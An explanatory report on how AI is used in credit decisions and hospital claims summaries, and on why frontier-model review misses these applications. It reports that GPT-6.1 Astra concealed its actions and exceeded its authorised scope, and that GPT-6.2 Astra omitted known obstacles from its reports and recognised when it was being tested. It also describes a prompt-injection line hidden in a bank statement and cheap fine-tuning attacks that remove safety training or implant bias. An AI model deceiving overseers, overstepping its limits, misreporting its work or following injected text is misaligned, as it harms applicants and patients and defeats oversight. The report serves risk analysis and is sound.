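# AI in credit decisions and hospital claims summaries without frontier-model review

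## What frontier-model review tests and which applications it misses

Banks and health insurers use artificial intelligence to help decide who gets a loan and which hospital bills to pay. Some of these systems calculate a score from a person's data. Others draft the memo that a loan officer reads or summarize a hospital record for the nurse who decides on a claim. In frontier-model review, the developer, a government body or an outside evaluator tests a highly capable general-purpose model before its release. This review does not examine the bank's or insurer's finished system, which may run on that model, an older one, or no language model at all.

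Suppose a bakery owner asks a bank for $80,000 to buy an oven. The bank's software pulls the owner's credit file and the bakery's account history. A scoring model, which uses statistics or machine learning to turn such data into a number, puts the probability of default at 7%. A generative model, which produces text, then reads the tax returns and drafts a credit memo. A loan officer looks at the score and the memo and decides. For a smaller loan, a software rule might decide without an officer.

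Suppose a 70-year-old man spends four nights in hospital with pneumonia, and the hospital bills his insurer. His record is several hundred pages long. A generative model condenses it into a claims summary of a page or two, and the insurer's software shows the summary next to the criteria for inpatient care, perhaps with a recommendation. A nurse at the insurer reads the summary but may not open the full record, and if the summary leaves out a night on oxygen, the stay looks unnecessary.

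The application in each of these invented cases is the whole system: the model, its instructions, its data sources, the software rules around it and the screen where staff see the output. The deployer is the bank or insurer that uses the application on real cases.

### Who reviews frontier models, and for what

Developers do most of the testing. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) put cyber capability first. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so OpenAI rates it "Critical" on its own scale. OpenAI also tested whether users could talk the model out of its restrictions (a "jailbreak"), whether text planted in a document or web page could hijack it (a "prompt injection"), and whether it stayed within its authority. In a simulation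 of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of this testing comes fairly close to office work. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and professional computer environments for unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and circumvention of controls. It found such actions significantly less likely than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

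OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the long technical document behind the overview, also has chapters on health and hallucinations. The health chapter includes HealthBench, which scores a model's replies in health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. This is probably the card's closest test to claims work, but the match is poor, because answering a health question well is a different task from condensing several hundred pages into one without losing the fact that decides payment. No heading in the first nine chapters concerns lending or insurance, and the tenth covers the dangerous capabilities that OpenAI tracks. Two outside bodies, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research, also contributed tests of alignment, which roughly means whether a model does what its developers and users intend.

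In the United States the federal government's part is voluntary. The executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a framework under which developers can, if they wish, give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". (The law firm Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) counts the 30 days back from public release, but the order's text counts them from the earlier hand-over to partners.)

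The order expressly creates no licence or preclearance requirement, and Crowell notes that it gives the government no power to stop a launch. The firm still calls it the most far-reaching federal venture into the AI market so far. That seems overstated, since the order requires nothing of developers, while President Biden's October 2023 order, since rescinded, required some of them to notify the government and share safety-test results. The 2026 order mentions community banks and rural hospitals only as infrastructure to defend against hackers. It doesn't address lenders' decisions about borrowers or insurers' decisions about patients.

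The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, reviews models under separate voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The department renamed it in June 2025 and directed it to focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The agreements do not cover the products that customers build with the models.

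Some states place light requirements on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets companies design their own risk practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices and authorizes government bodies to check their claims. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that the law is meant to generate evidence for later policy, and that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

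The European Union goes furthest. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to be in this second group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating a model itself, restricting its availability on the market, and fining the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

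The EU's review is binding, but it still examines the model, and mostly for very large risks. The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include risks to public health and fundamental rights, but the code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance singles out four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the company's practices for models that the Act covers. A short Blockport news item, *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, reports that the framework reserves "systemic risk" for cases where a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. An insurer that wrongly refused ten thousand hospital claims, one at a time, would do a great deal of harm but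 fall far short of that definition.

### The model that OpenAI held back

Developers sometimes hold a model to a standard of conduct as well as testing it for dangerous capabilities. In this report, a behavioural bar is a stated standard of conduct that a system must meet in tests before anyone uses it. The phrase has no legal meaning. The clearest recent example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

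GPT-6.1 Astra tried to hide the truth about what it had or had not done during a task, and it acted beyond its authorisation. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model used third-party tools and services and went beyond its assignment without asking a human for permission. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on authorised scope and one on reporting its actions. Kanchwala's account compares the model with its predecessor, not with a fixed pass mark.

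Either failing would matter in a bank. A model could add a false statement to the credit memo that it had checked the bakery's tax return against its bank statements. An agentic system, in which a model takes a series of actions with software tools, might send the refusal letter before anyone had approved it. Developers help deployers by screening for these tendencies.

By 21 November, OpenAI had published the safety documentation for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it offers to businesses and developers alongside a cheaper model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on that documentation, reports that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz infers that if tests grow more misleading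 as models improve, level scores mean that developers are losing ground. That inference depends on how much the models' awareness distorts their scores, which is hard to measure. The finding about omissions does not depend on it, and is more worrying for a claims application, because a nurse would need to know if the model could not read a scan or if a laboratory report was missing from the file.

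A lender that tests its application with one model version and then moves to the next cannot assume that every behaviour has stayed the same or improved. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, and within three months OpenAI had shelved one successor for doing worse on two measures and released another that did worse on a third measure.

### From tested model to working application

Even if the model version never changes, the deployer's choices alter its output. In the hospital claim, for example, the same model can produce quite different summaries of the same four-night stay.

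Every application gives the model standing instructions that describe its job. An insurer might tell it to summarise the patient's condition on each day of the stay, or to report any evidence that the patient could have gone home sooner. The second request is legitimate, but a model that follows it faithfully will tilt the summary towards refusing the claim. Both summaries would pass a test of whether the model follows instructions.

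A record of several hundred pages may be too long or too expensive to send to the model whole, so many applications use a search step to select the passages most likely to matter and send only those. Suppose the search step misses the decisive page in one record out of twenty. Even the most capable model will then lack the decisive fact in those cases and, unless it has some other clue, will write a fluent summary without it. Leaving out a fact that could change the decision is a material omission. This one would involve no deception or unauthorised action, so a model could meet the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed and still contribute to such an omission.

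In fine-tuning, the deployer or a software vendor continues training the model on its own examples, such as past claims and the decisions staff made on them. The model learns the organization's format and vocabulary, and may also learn its past mistakes. It can also lose behavior that the developer trained into it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten deliberately chosen examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, was enough to remove most of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ordinary, well-meant training data also weakened it, though by less. Those models are now old and developers have since worked on the problem, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for current systems. There is still reason to test again after fine-tuning, because the deployer is running a model with different parameters from the one that was reviewed.

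Software rules applied after the model can decide the outcome whatever the model wrote. If a rule sends every claim without the phrase "supplemental oxygen" to a queue for likely refusal, a claim whose summary uses the equivalent phrase "on 3 litres by nasal cannula" goes to the wrong queue. A bank that refuses everyone above a 6% probability of default turns the bakery owner down, while a bank with the same scoring model and an 8% limit lends. Screen layout also affects how people read a case, for example whether they see a recommendation in large type above a link to the record or the record itself with the recommendation underneath.

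A developer could not test all this in advance, because it does not have the insurer's instructions, search step, rules or patients' records. Testing the application is a separate job from testing the model, and only the deployer, or someone the deployer gives access to, can do it.

### Three kinds of application

How much a passed review is worth depends on what the application runs on.

The bakery's 7% default estimate came from a scoring model, which frontier reviewers have no reason to examine. Such a model may be little more than a weighted sum of a few dozen variables. It cannot write code, so a cyber benchmark does not apply, and it does only one thing, so the EU's duties for general-purpose models do not apply either. It can still do harm. Perhaps 12 in 100 borrowers with a score of 7% default, or perhaps a variable that looks neutral puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage without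 sufficient justification, which lawyers call disparate impact. Frontier-model review does not address either problem. If the bank drafts its memos with a model that did well in every test, that does not make the score beside the memo more reliable.

When an application is built on a reviewed model, the passed review shows that a particular version met the developer's standards on the behaviours tested, under the developer's test conditions. One such behaviour is resistance to prompt injection, which matters here because loan files and medical records are full of text written by outsiders. A borrower could hide a line in a PDF bank statement telling the model to describe the business as sound. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to such attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a comparison between two models does not give the bank a failure rate for its own document pipeline.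 The review also doesn't show whether the memos get the bakery's income right, whether two applicants who differ only in name receive the same treatment, or how often a claims summary omits a decisive fact.

**An application built on an open-weight or modified model.** An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so deployers can keep confidential records on their own machines. The developer may well have tested the original model, and outside bodies may have too, but those results don't show how fine-tuning changed it, and they don't cover protections that the developer supplies as a service. For instance, OpenAI monitors all tool-using activity in its external deployment of GPT-6 Astra for signs of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly treats protection after release as a separate layer from sandboxes during research and alignment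 tests for internal use. An insurer that runs a downloaded model on its own servers has only the monitoring it builds or buys.

Laws governing models do little to close that gap. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a model developer's duties only if, as a rule of thumb, the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Hardly any insurer's fine-tuning will come close to that threshold. In the United States, the June 2026 order allows developers to submit models voluntarily but makes no provision for a deployer that has altered one.

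An application that has not undergone frontier-model review may still face other forms of review. Banks validate, monitor and document the models they rely on, a practice known as model risk management, and supervisors examine how they do it. The EU classifies the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, and insurance regulators restrict the use of algorithms to refuse care. These rules apply mainly to the companies that make the decisions, and a lender cannot comply with them simply by citing a model's system card.

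## How an AI output becomes a loan decision

A loan application usually passes through several pieces of software, and sometimes one or two people, before the lender accepts or refuses it. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells software for this work, says AI agents share the job with fixed rules, data feeds and human reviewers. A language model can supply a number early in the process even when the rule that refuses the loan contains no AI.

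Suppose a bus driver applies online for a $12,000 personal loan to repair a roof. The driver earns $5,000 a month before tax and would pay $1,900 a month towards debts, including the new loan. The lender asks for pay stubs and bank statements, and the file goes through these steps:

| Step | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document intake | Pay stubs, bank statements, identity document | A sorted file | Software labels a pay stub as a bank statement and reports proof of income as missing |
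| Data extraction | The sorted documents | Income, employer and balances as separate fields | Software enters take-home pay as gross pay |
| Credit-bureau data | Name, address, identity number | Debts, card limits, payment history | The bureau's record includes a stranger's debt |
| Score | Extracted fields and bureau data | Probability of default | The economy has changed since the model's training data |
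| Cut-off and policy rules | Probability and ratios | Approve, refuse or refer | A sound rule acts on a wrong ratio |
| Referral to an underwriter | A borderline file and a summary of it | A person's assessment | The summary leaves out the fact that would settle the case |
| Decision | Score, rule results, any assessment | Loan, counter-offer or refusal | Staff correct a figure but nobody reruns the decision |
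| Reasons for refusal | The refusal and the factors behind it | A notice to the applicant | The notice names a factor that did not drive the refusal |

Some lenders ask applicants for few documents. Affirm, which lends to shoppers at the moment of purchase, says it uses credit-agency data, the shopper's repayment history with the company and details of the purchase. In January 2026 it said it was also using bank balances and cash-flow trends for some cardholders. A lender like this has no pay stub to misread, but an error in credit-agency data can still hurt the applicant.

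### The score and the cut-off

Logistic regression, the traditional kind of scoring model, adds up the risk factors in a file and converts the total into a probability. Here is an invented version with three inputs:

z = −5.5 + 0.04D + 1.5U + 0.6M

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

D is the debt-to-income ratio, or monthly debt payments as a percentage of gross monthly income. U is the fraction of the applicant's card limits in use, and M is the number of missed payments in the past two years. The result, p, is the probability of default. The lender finds the weights by fitting the formula to past loans, so that the probabilities match as closely as possible which borrowers defaulted.

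The driver has a ratio of 38%, uses half of the card limits and has missed one payment. So z = −5.5 + 1.52 + 0.75 + 0.60 = −2.63, and p is about 6.7%.

The lender decides whether 6.7% is acceptable by choosing a cut-off, largely on commercial grounds. If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $9,000, the lender breaks even at a default probability of 10%, because the earnings from nine repaid loans cover the loss from one default. The driver's 6.7% is below a 10% cut-off, so the driver passes.

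Many lenders now use gradient-boosted trees instead. A decision tree sorts applicants into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether they missed a payment in the past six months, and gives each group a number. Training builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' error. The model adds the numbers from all the trees to get z, then converts z to a probability as before.

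Trees can capture combinations that the simple formula misses. In the formula, going from 50% to 90% of a card limit adds 0.6 to z for everyone. For the same increase, a set of trees might add almost nothing for a borrower who always pays on time and a great deal for one who missed two payments last spring. But with trees there is no single weight for card use, and scores can jump when an applicant crosses one of the thresholds in the questions.

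PYMNTS reports in *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) that Affirm's new underwriting model, live at US checkouts by September 2026, is a transformer, the design behind large language models. It learns from the order and timing of events in a credit history. A model of this type can distinguish one missed payment followed by a clean year from a clean year followed by one missed payment, which the simple formula treats as identical. Affirm's model is still a scoring model, even though it shares an architecture with chatbots.

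### A misread pay stub

The driver must also satisfy the lender's policy rules, which are fixed conditions separate from the score. Under one rule, the lender refuses anyone whose debt-to-income ratio is above 43%. The driver has debt payments of $1,900 on an income of $5,000, so the ratio is 38%, which is under the limit.

Suppose the pay stub shows gross pay of $5,000 and net pay of $4,000 after tax and deductions, and the extraction software enters $4,000 as gross income. The ratio becomes 1,900 / 4,000 = 47.5%, and the lender refuses the loan under the rule. The default probability also rises, to 9.5%, but it is still under the cut-off, so the refusal comes from the rule alone. The lender tells the driver that debt is too high in relation to income, which is true of the figures in the file but not of the driver's actual finances.

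Some common safeguards would not catch the mistake. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (American Banker, 2026) reports that developers at TD Bank Group, a large Canadian bank, tell their mortgage agent to use a calculator or spreadsheet for sums because language models are unreliable at arithmetic. That is sensible, but a calculator would still divide 1,900 by 4,000 even though the 4,000 is wrong. Comparing the pay stub with the driver's bank deposits would reinforce the mistake, because the employer pays in $4,000 a month and the bank statements seem to confirm the wrong figure. Wehmeyer told Mills that the industry should worry most about an agent that "gets something wrong in a way that looks right". The software could catch this mistake by testing whether gross pay minus deductions equals net pay on the stub, or by comparing the monthly figure with the year-to-date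 total.

Lenders are more likely to notice a mistaken approval than a mistaken denial. PYMNTS's *Mortgage Underwriters Get an AI Agent Assist* describes borrowers who were approved on payroll data that did not match their bank deposits, which led to rework and failed deals. If such a loan goes ahead and the borrower defaults, the lender can learn from the error. In American Banker's *UnitedHealthcare's AI missteps a cautionary tale for banks*, Kareem Saleh, whose company FairPlay tests lending models for fairness, argues in favour of AI in lending because lenders can observe whether borrowers repay and use that objective feedback to refine their models.

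The argument holds only for loans that the lender makes. Because the lender refused the driver, it has no repayment record from which to learn that the loan would have been fine. Good default figures won't reveal the error, which stays hidden unless the driver complains or staff recheck a sample of refusals against the original documents.

### Where the stated reasons come from

Lenders attach reason codes, which are short standard phrases, to a refusal. In the United States, these codes supply the reasons in the adverse action notice, which tells an applicant of a refusal or worse terms. The right codes depend on which part of the system refused the applicant. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the reasons for a refusal based on a score must be factors that the system actually scored, and the reason for a refusal under an automatic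 rule must be the specific factor in that rule. If the score falls in a grey band and an underwriter then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the underwriter's review.

The driver's notice must therefore name the debt-to-income ratio. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary does not require it to print the $4,000 figure, which is the one detail that would let the driver spot the mistake at once.

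When a score causes the refusal, the lender has to work out which inputs contributed most to it. The CFPB accepts comparing each factor with the average for all applicants, or with applicants who only just passed. For example, another applicant has a debt-to-income ratio of 41%, card use of 90% and two missed payments. The formula gives a default probability of about 21%, well over the cut-off. In the invented figures below, each gap is the applicant's difference from the average multiplied by the factor's weight, so a larger gap means more added risk.

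| Factor | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Gap in z | Average of those who just passed | Gap in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 41% | 30% | 0.44 | 38% | 0.12 |
| Card use | 90% | 30% | 0.90 | 70% | 0.30 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.60 |

Card use is the main reason in the first comparison and missed payments in the second. In this example, the notice can list all three factors. A model with two hundred inputs is harder, because the CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant, and the choice of comparison group can determine which four appear.

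Boosted trees have no fixed weights to multiply, so lenders need another way to divide up the score. A common one is SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Suppose heavy card use alone adds 0.2 to z, a recent missed payment alone adds 0.4, and the two together add 1.2. If SHAP counts card use first, it assigns 0.2 to card use and the remaining 1.0 to the missed payment. In the other order, it assigns 0.4 to the missed payment and 0.8 to card use. SHAP averages the two orders, giving 0.5 to card use and 0.7 to the missed payment, so the notice lists the missed payment first. This is a reasonable convention, but others can rank the factors differently.

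A language model that writes the refusal letter may have none of these numbers. If it receives only the application and the word "refused", it will produce the reasons usually given for refusing such a file. If the second applicant's file mentions a bankruptcy nine years ago, the letter may well cite it, even though the scoring formula has no term for bankruptcy. The applicant might then wait for the bankruptcy to drop off the record instead of paying down the cards, which would have helped. Giving the model the reason codes reduces this risk, but it can still add plausible details of its own. It is safer to have ordinary code choose the reasons and to limit the language model to rewording them.

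An explanation is harder to check if the language model itself recommended refusing the loan, since there may be no separate list of each factor's contribution to compare it with. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always the first option. The models then leaned towards the first option on new questions, but their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. The size of the effect may differ in newer models, but a fluent explanation is still weak evidence of what produced the recommendation.

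Methods such as SHAP can be applied to language models too. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a test in which researchers fine-tuned five models on about 8,400 short financial reports to help underwriters decide whether to fund small businesses. Three experts assessed 70 cases over three rounds, using heatmaps that coloured words red if they pushed towards "reject" and green if they pushed towards "fund". Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, did best, and BERT, a much smaller and older model, did worst. The experts could judge whether the coloured words looked like good reasons for a decision, but they couldn't tell by looking whether those words had influenced the model's output.

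### Language models around the score

According to *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026), language models can be used at many stages of lending "without serving as the underlying credit-scoring model". They can extract figures from tax forms and pay stubs, identify missing information, compare a business with its peers and draft credit memos. As the driver's case illustrates, a model that only reads documents can still determine the outcome by supplying one number to a rule.

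A memo influences the loan decision less directly. If the bakery owner wants $80,000 for an oven, one draft might open with three years of rising sales, and another might open by saying that a single café chain buys 40% of the bread. Both could be accurate, but they could easily give the loan officer different views of the risk.

A recommendation goes further by giving the officer a default answer. The officer may be able to accept it with one click but need to write a paragraph to justify rejecting it, so the decision depends heavily on how closely the officer examines the file.

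Agentic systems can also affect how an application proceeds by requesting another document, marking a discrepancy or sending the file to a particular queue. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender without enough data for a decision may refuse an application as incomplete if the applicant could have provided the missing data. An agent that fails to recognise a readable pay stub could therefore cause a refusal before anyone has assessed whether the applicant can repay.

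### What lenders have put into use

American Banker reported in late 2024 that banks were still slow to use AI in lending decisions. Those that talked about using it mostly used scoring models to approve people whose conventional credit scores were too low. Verity Credit Union in Seattle, for example, used a model from the vendor Zest AI to score applicants for credit cards, personal loans and unsecured car loans.

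TD has one of the best-documented language-model systems in lending. Its agent, in production since January 2026 and announced that May, prepares applications for mortgages and home-equity credit lines. According to TD (2026), the agent classifies the client's documents, extracts information, calculates income, checks figures against selected policy requirements, looks for discrepancies and writes a summary memo for the underwriter. The bank says this takes under three minutes on average, down from 15 hours. A human credit adjudicator makes the decision.

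This arrangement would give the bus driver a better chance than an automatic refusal, because a person could open the pay stub. But the same misread figure would go into the income calculation, the policy check and the memo. Because all three would be consistent, the adjudicator might think the file was in order. Patrick Hall of George Washington University, who was positive about TD's project overall, warned in American Banker that people who check AI output can get bored and fail to check everything carefully.

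TD says the agent's results are more accurate as well as faster, but its announcement doesn't include an error rate for the agent or for the staff who did the work before. Judging the accuracy claim requires both rates, since people misread pay stubs too. TD handles hundreds of thousands of mortgages a year, so even a low error rate would affect many files. If one file in 500 had the wrong income, 400 of every 200,000 would be wrong. Chad Koziel, an assistant vice president at the bank, told American Banker that researchers and subject experts test the agent before launch and that the bank monitors its accuracy afterwards.

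Koziel declined to say which model the agent runs on. TD uses models it builds itself, open-source models, and commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model that calculates a mortgage applicant's income went through frontier-model review.

Other lenders have reported time savings in business lending. ConnectOne Bank in New Jersey says an agent from the software company nCino cut the time spent on document tasks by 60% over three months (Lucy, *How ConnectOne Bank uses AI to save time on admin work*, 2026). First Internet Bank of Indiana uses agents for compliance reviews of applicants for Small Business Administration loans. A review that used to take eight to ten hours now takes less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). Neither figure measures how often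 the agents make mistakes.

Customers Bank in Pennsylvania is at an earlier stage. PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026) reports that the bank's pilot closed selected commercial loans in seven days, compared with a typical 30 to 60, and that its parent company said on 22 October 2026 it was scaling up the process. If the bank selected straightforward loans for the pilot, they would probably have closed faster than average without AI, so loans may take longer than seven days once the process is used more widely.

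As of December 2025, the Dutch bank ING was approving 65% of its unsecured consumer loans in the Netherlands within five minutes, as a result of a project it had launched three years earlier (S&P Global, 2025). Its agentic project for mortgages was due to start in 2026 and would automate data collection and credit checks but leave personal advice to people.

McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business* found that no bank had fully deployed generative AI to synthesise information for credit decisions, though 27% of institutions were piloting it. TD's agent nearly fits that description, so the finding is probably out of date. The Credit Union Connection reports that 67% of 106 US lenders surveyed in August 2025 had implemented generative AI strategies or planned to by 2026. Zest AI, which sells AI to lenders, commissioned the survey, and the 67% combines working systems with plans,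 so it is a poor guide to how many loans involve a language model.

In June 2026 The Financial Express reported that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had begun asking banks, during routine examinations, to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending. The answers could matter a good deal because the supervisors' revised guidance on model risk management does not cover generative or agentic AI (Bowman, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*). For a single loan, the guidance can therefore apply to the applicant's score but not to the generative model used to extract the applicant's income.

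## What audits of language models as loan underwriters have found

Researchers have tested whether details in a loan file that should have no bearing on the decision, such as the applicant's name or the racial make-up of the neighbourhood, change a language model's recommendation. They usually do this by asking the model to act as a mortgage underwriter. Their results conflict. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, found that small open-weight models refused applications from minority neighbourhoods up to 20.6 percentage points more often than the same applications placed in white neighbourhoods. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five much larger models and found no difference by race or gender that remained significant after statistical correction.

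### How a counterfactual audit works

A researcher takes a set of loan applications, real or invented, and makes two versions of each. The versions have the same income, debts and loan amount but differ in one detail that signals the applicant's group, such as a name that Americans associate with Black or white people. The researcher gives the model each version in a separate session, so that it can't compare them, and records whether it approves or refuses the loan. If the answers differ systematically, the detail is the cause, because nothing else changed. Economists used the same method to study hiring, by sending employers fictitious résumés under different names.

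Suppose an audit has 1,000 pairs of applications, each with a minority version and a white version. The model approves both versions in 700 pairs and refuses both in 240. It refuses only the minority version in 40 pairs and only the white version in the other 20. In total, it refuses 280 minority versions (28%) and 260 white versions (26%), a gap of 2 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily produce a gap like this. The test sets aside the 940 pairs with matching answers and uses only the 60 split pairs. If the detail made no difference, each split pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the split would be close to 30–30. The statistic measures how far it is from even:

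(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400 / 60 = 6.67

If the detail had no effect, about 1 in 100 audits would produce a value at least this large by chance (p ≈ 0.01), so most researchers would conclude that the detail affected the decisions.

Sixty applications got different answers in the two versions, which the 2-point gap understates. If 30 had favored each version, the gap would have been zero. Some of the 60 differences may be random, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Sending the same version twice shows how often that happens.

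Audits that cover several groups, states or question formats also risk finding differences by chance, because they make many comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, 36 comparisons would produce about two "significant" results even if the model treated everyone alike. Researchers therefore apply a correction that requires stronger evidence for each result.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler mistake they made in an early draft. They compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores across six groups with the difference between two identical runs, found a ratio of about 2.4, and treated it as substantial bias. Nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing six numbers with two, because the highest and lowest of six random numbers are, on average, about 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers.

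### Neighbourhood as the signal

Agarwal and colleagues began with real mortgage applications from 2023, which US lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They chose applications from Black, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods in five states and matched each one to a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. This gave them 8,373 pairs.

The prompt included the applicant's income, the loan amount, the debt-to-income ratio, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, the neighbourhood's income relative to the metropolitan area's, and the neighbourhood's percentage of minority residents. Only the two neighbourhood figures changed between versions. Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters assessed both versions under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations.

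With no instruction about bias, Llama-3.1-8B refused the minority version significantly more often in all 15 combinations of state and group. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, at 54.7% against 34.0% (20.6 points before rounding). The average gap across the 15 combinations was 12.0 points for this model, 8.8 for a version of it fine-tuned for finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 for Mistral-7B.

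Mistral's reasons for refusal differed between the two versions, although it looks fair on these figures. Among the New York applications that it refused in both versions, it gave the catch-all reason "Other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the white-neighbourhood ones. Unlike a debt ratio, "Other" gives an applicant nothing specific to dispute. In Georgia, the finance model cited credit history more often for Black neighbourhoods (52.6% against 45.9%), although the prompt contained no credit history. If a lender copied these reasons into its refusal notices, an audit of approval rates alone would not catch the problem.

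The size of the decision gaps is probably due in part to the sample. Real lenders had refused all of these applications, so many were likely to be weak or borderline cases, in which a small influence can change the decision. The prompt also left out the credit score, which most underwriters would look at first. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that missing financial data may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood.

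### Names as the signal

Vohra and Ravikiran put each of 12 invented credit files from AgentFairBench under 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They did the same with files for hiring and medical triage. They tested three closed models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open-weight models (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). Each model gave three kinds of answer: a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, and a ranking of four applications. The study used 40,726 requests in total.

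The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female names in three fields and three formats. None showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In lending, Black names scored 0.045 points higher than white names on the five-point scale (95% interval 0.016 to 0.074), a tiny difference that favours Black applicants, if it is real.

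A null result rules out only differences that the study could have detected. This study could reliably detect a gap of about 0.04 points in the lending ratings, which is sensitive, but only gaps above about 0.13 positions in the lending rankings. When the researchers added artificial gaps to the triage rankings, they measured a gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not clearly distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The study used only 12 credit files, so it provides little evidence about unusual applicants.

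Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England reached a similar result with a smaller model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They gave it 1,500 pairs of synthetic mortgage applications, each pair with one Black name and one white name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10 (McNemar's test, p = 0.83).

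They then compared the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) for the Black-named and white-named versions in each pair, and averaged the differences over all pairs. The average difference grew through most of the model's layers, even though the answers hardly differed. Next they amplified this difference and added it to the middle layers while the model processed 32 white-named applications that it had approved. At the strongest setting, almost all the approvals became refusals. Applying the opposite change to refused Black-named applications produced few approvals. Differences between two sets of names from the same racial group had much less effect, so the refusals were not simply the result of changing names.

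The experiment shows that Gemma's fair behaviour is fragile, but not that the model treats applicants unfairly in normal use, since no ordinary loan file amplifies its activations in this way. In a deliberate attack, Tripathy and Buckmann made the model consistently biased against Black names by training 5,888 of its 12 billion parameters on 500 pairs, which cost less than a dollar of computing.

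### Race stated in the file

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2024, revised June 2025), Cook and Kazinnik told five open models from mid-2024 each mortgage applicant's race outright and asked what interest rate to offer. They simulated the 197 applicants from the statistics of real 2019 applications. When the prompt included the applicant's finances, all five models quoted Black applicants higher rates on average, by 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). On the average loan of $285,000, 32 basis points adds about $900 to the first year's interest.

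Cook and Kazinnik cite research on real lenders that found a gap of 6.5 basis points after adjusting for similar financial variables. Four of the five models had a larger gap. But the rate changed with race for only 17% to 42% of the profiles, depending on the model.

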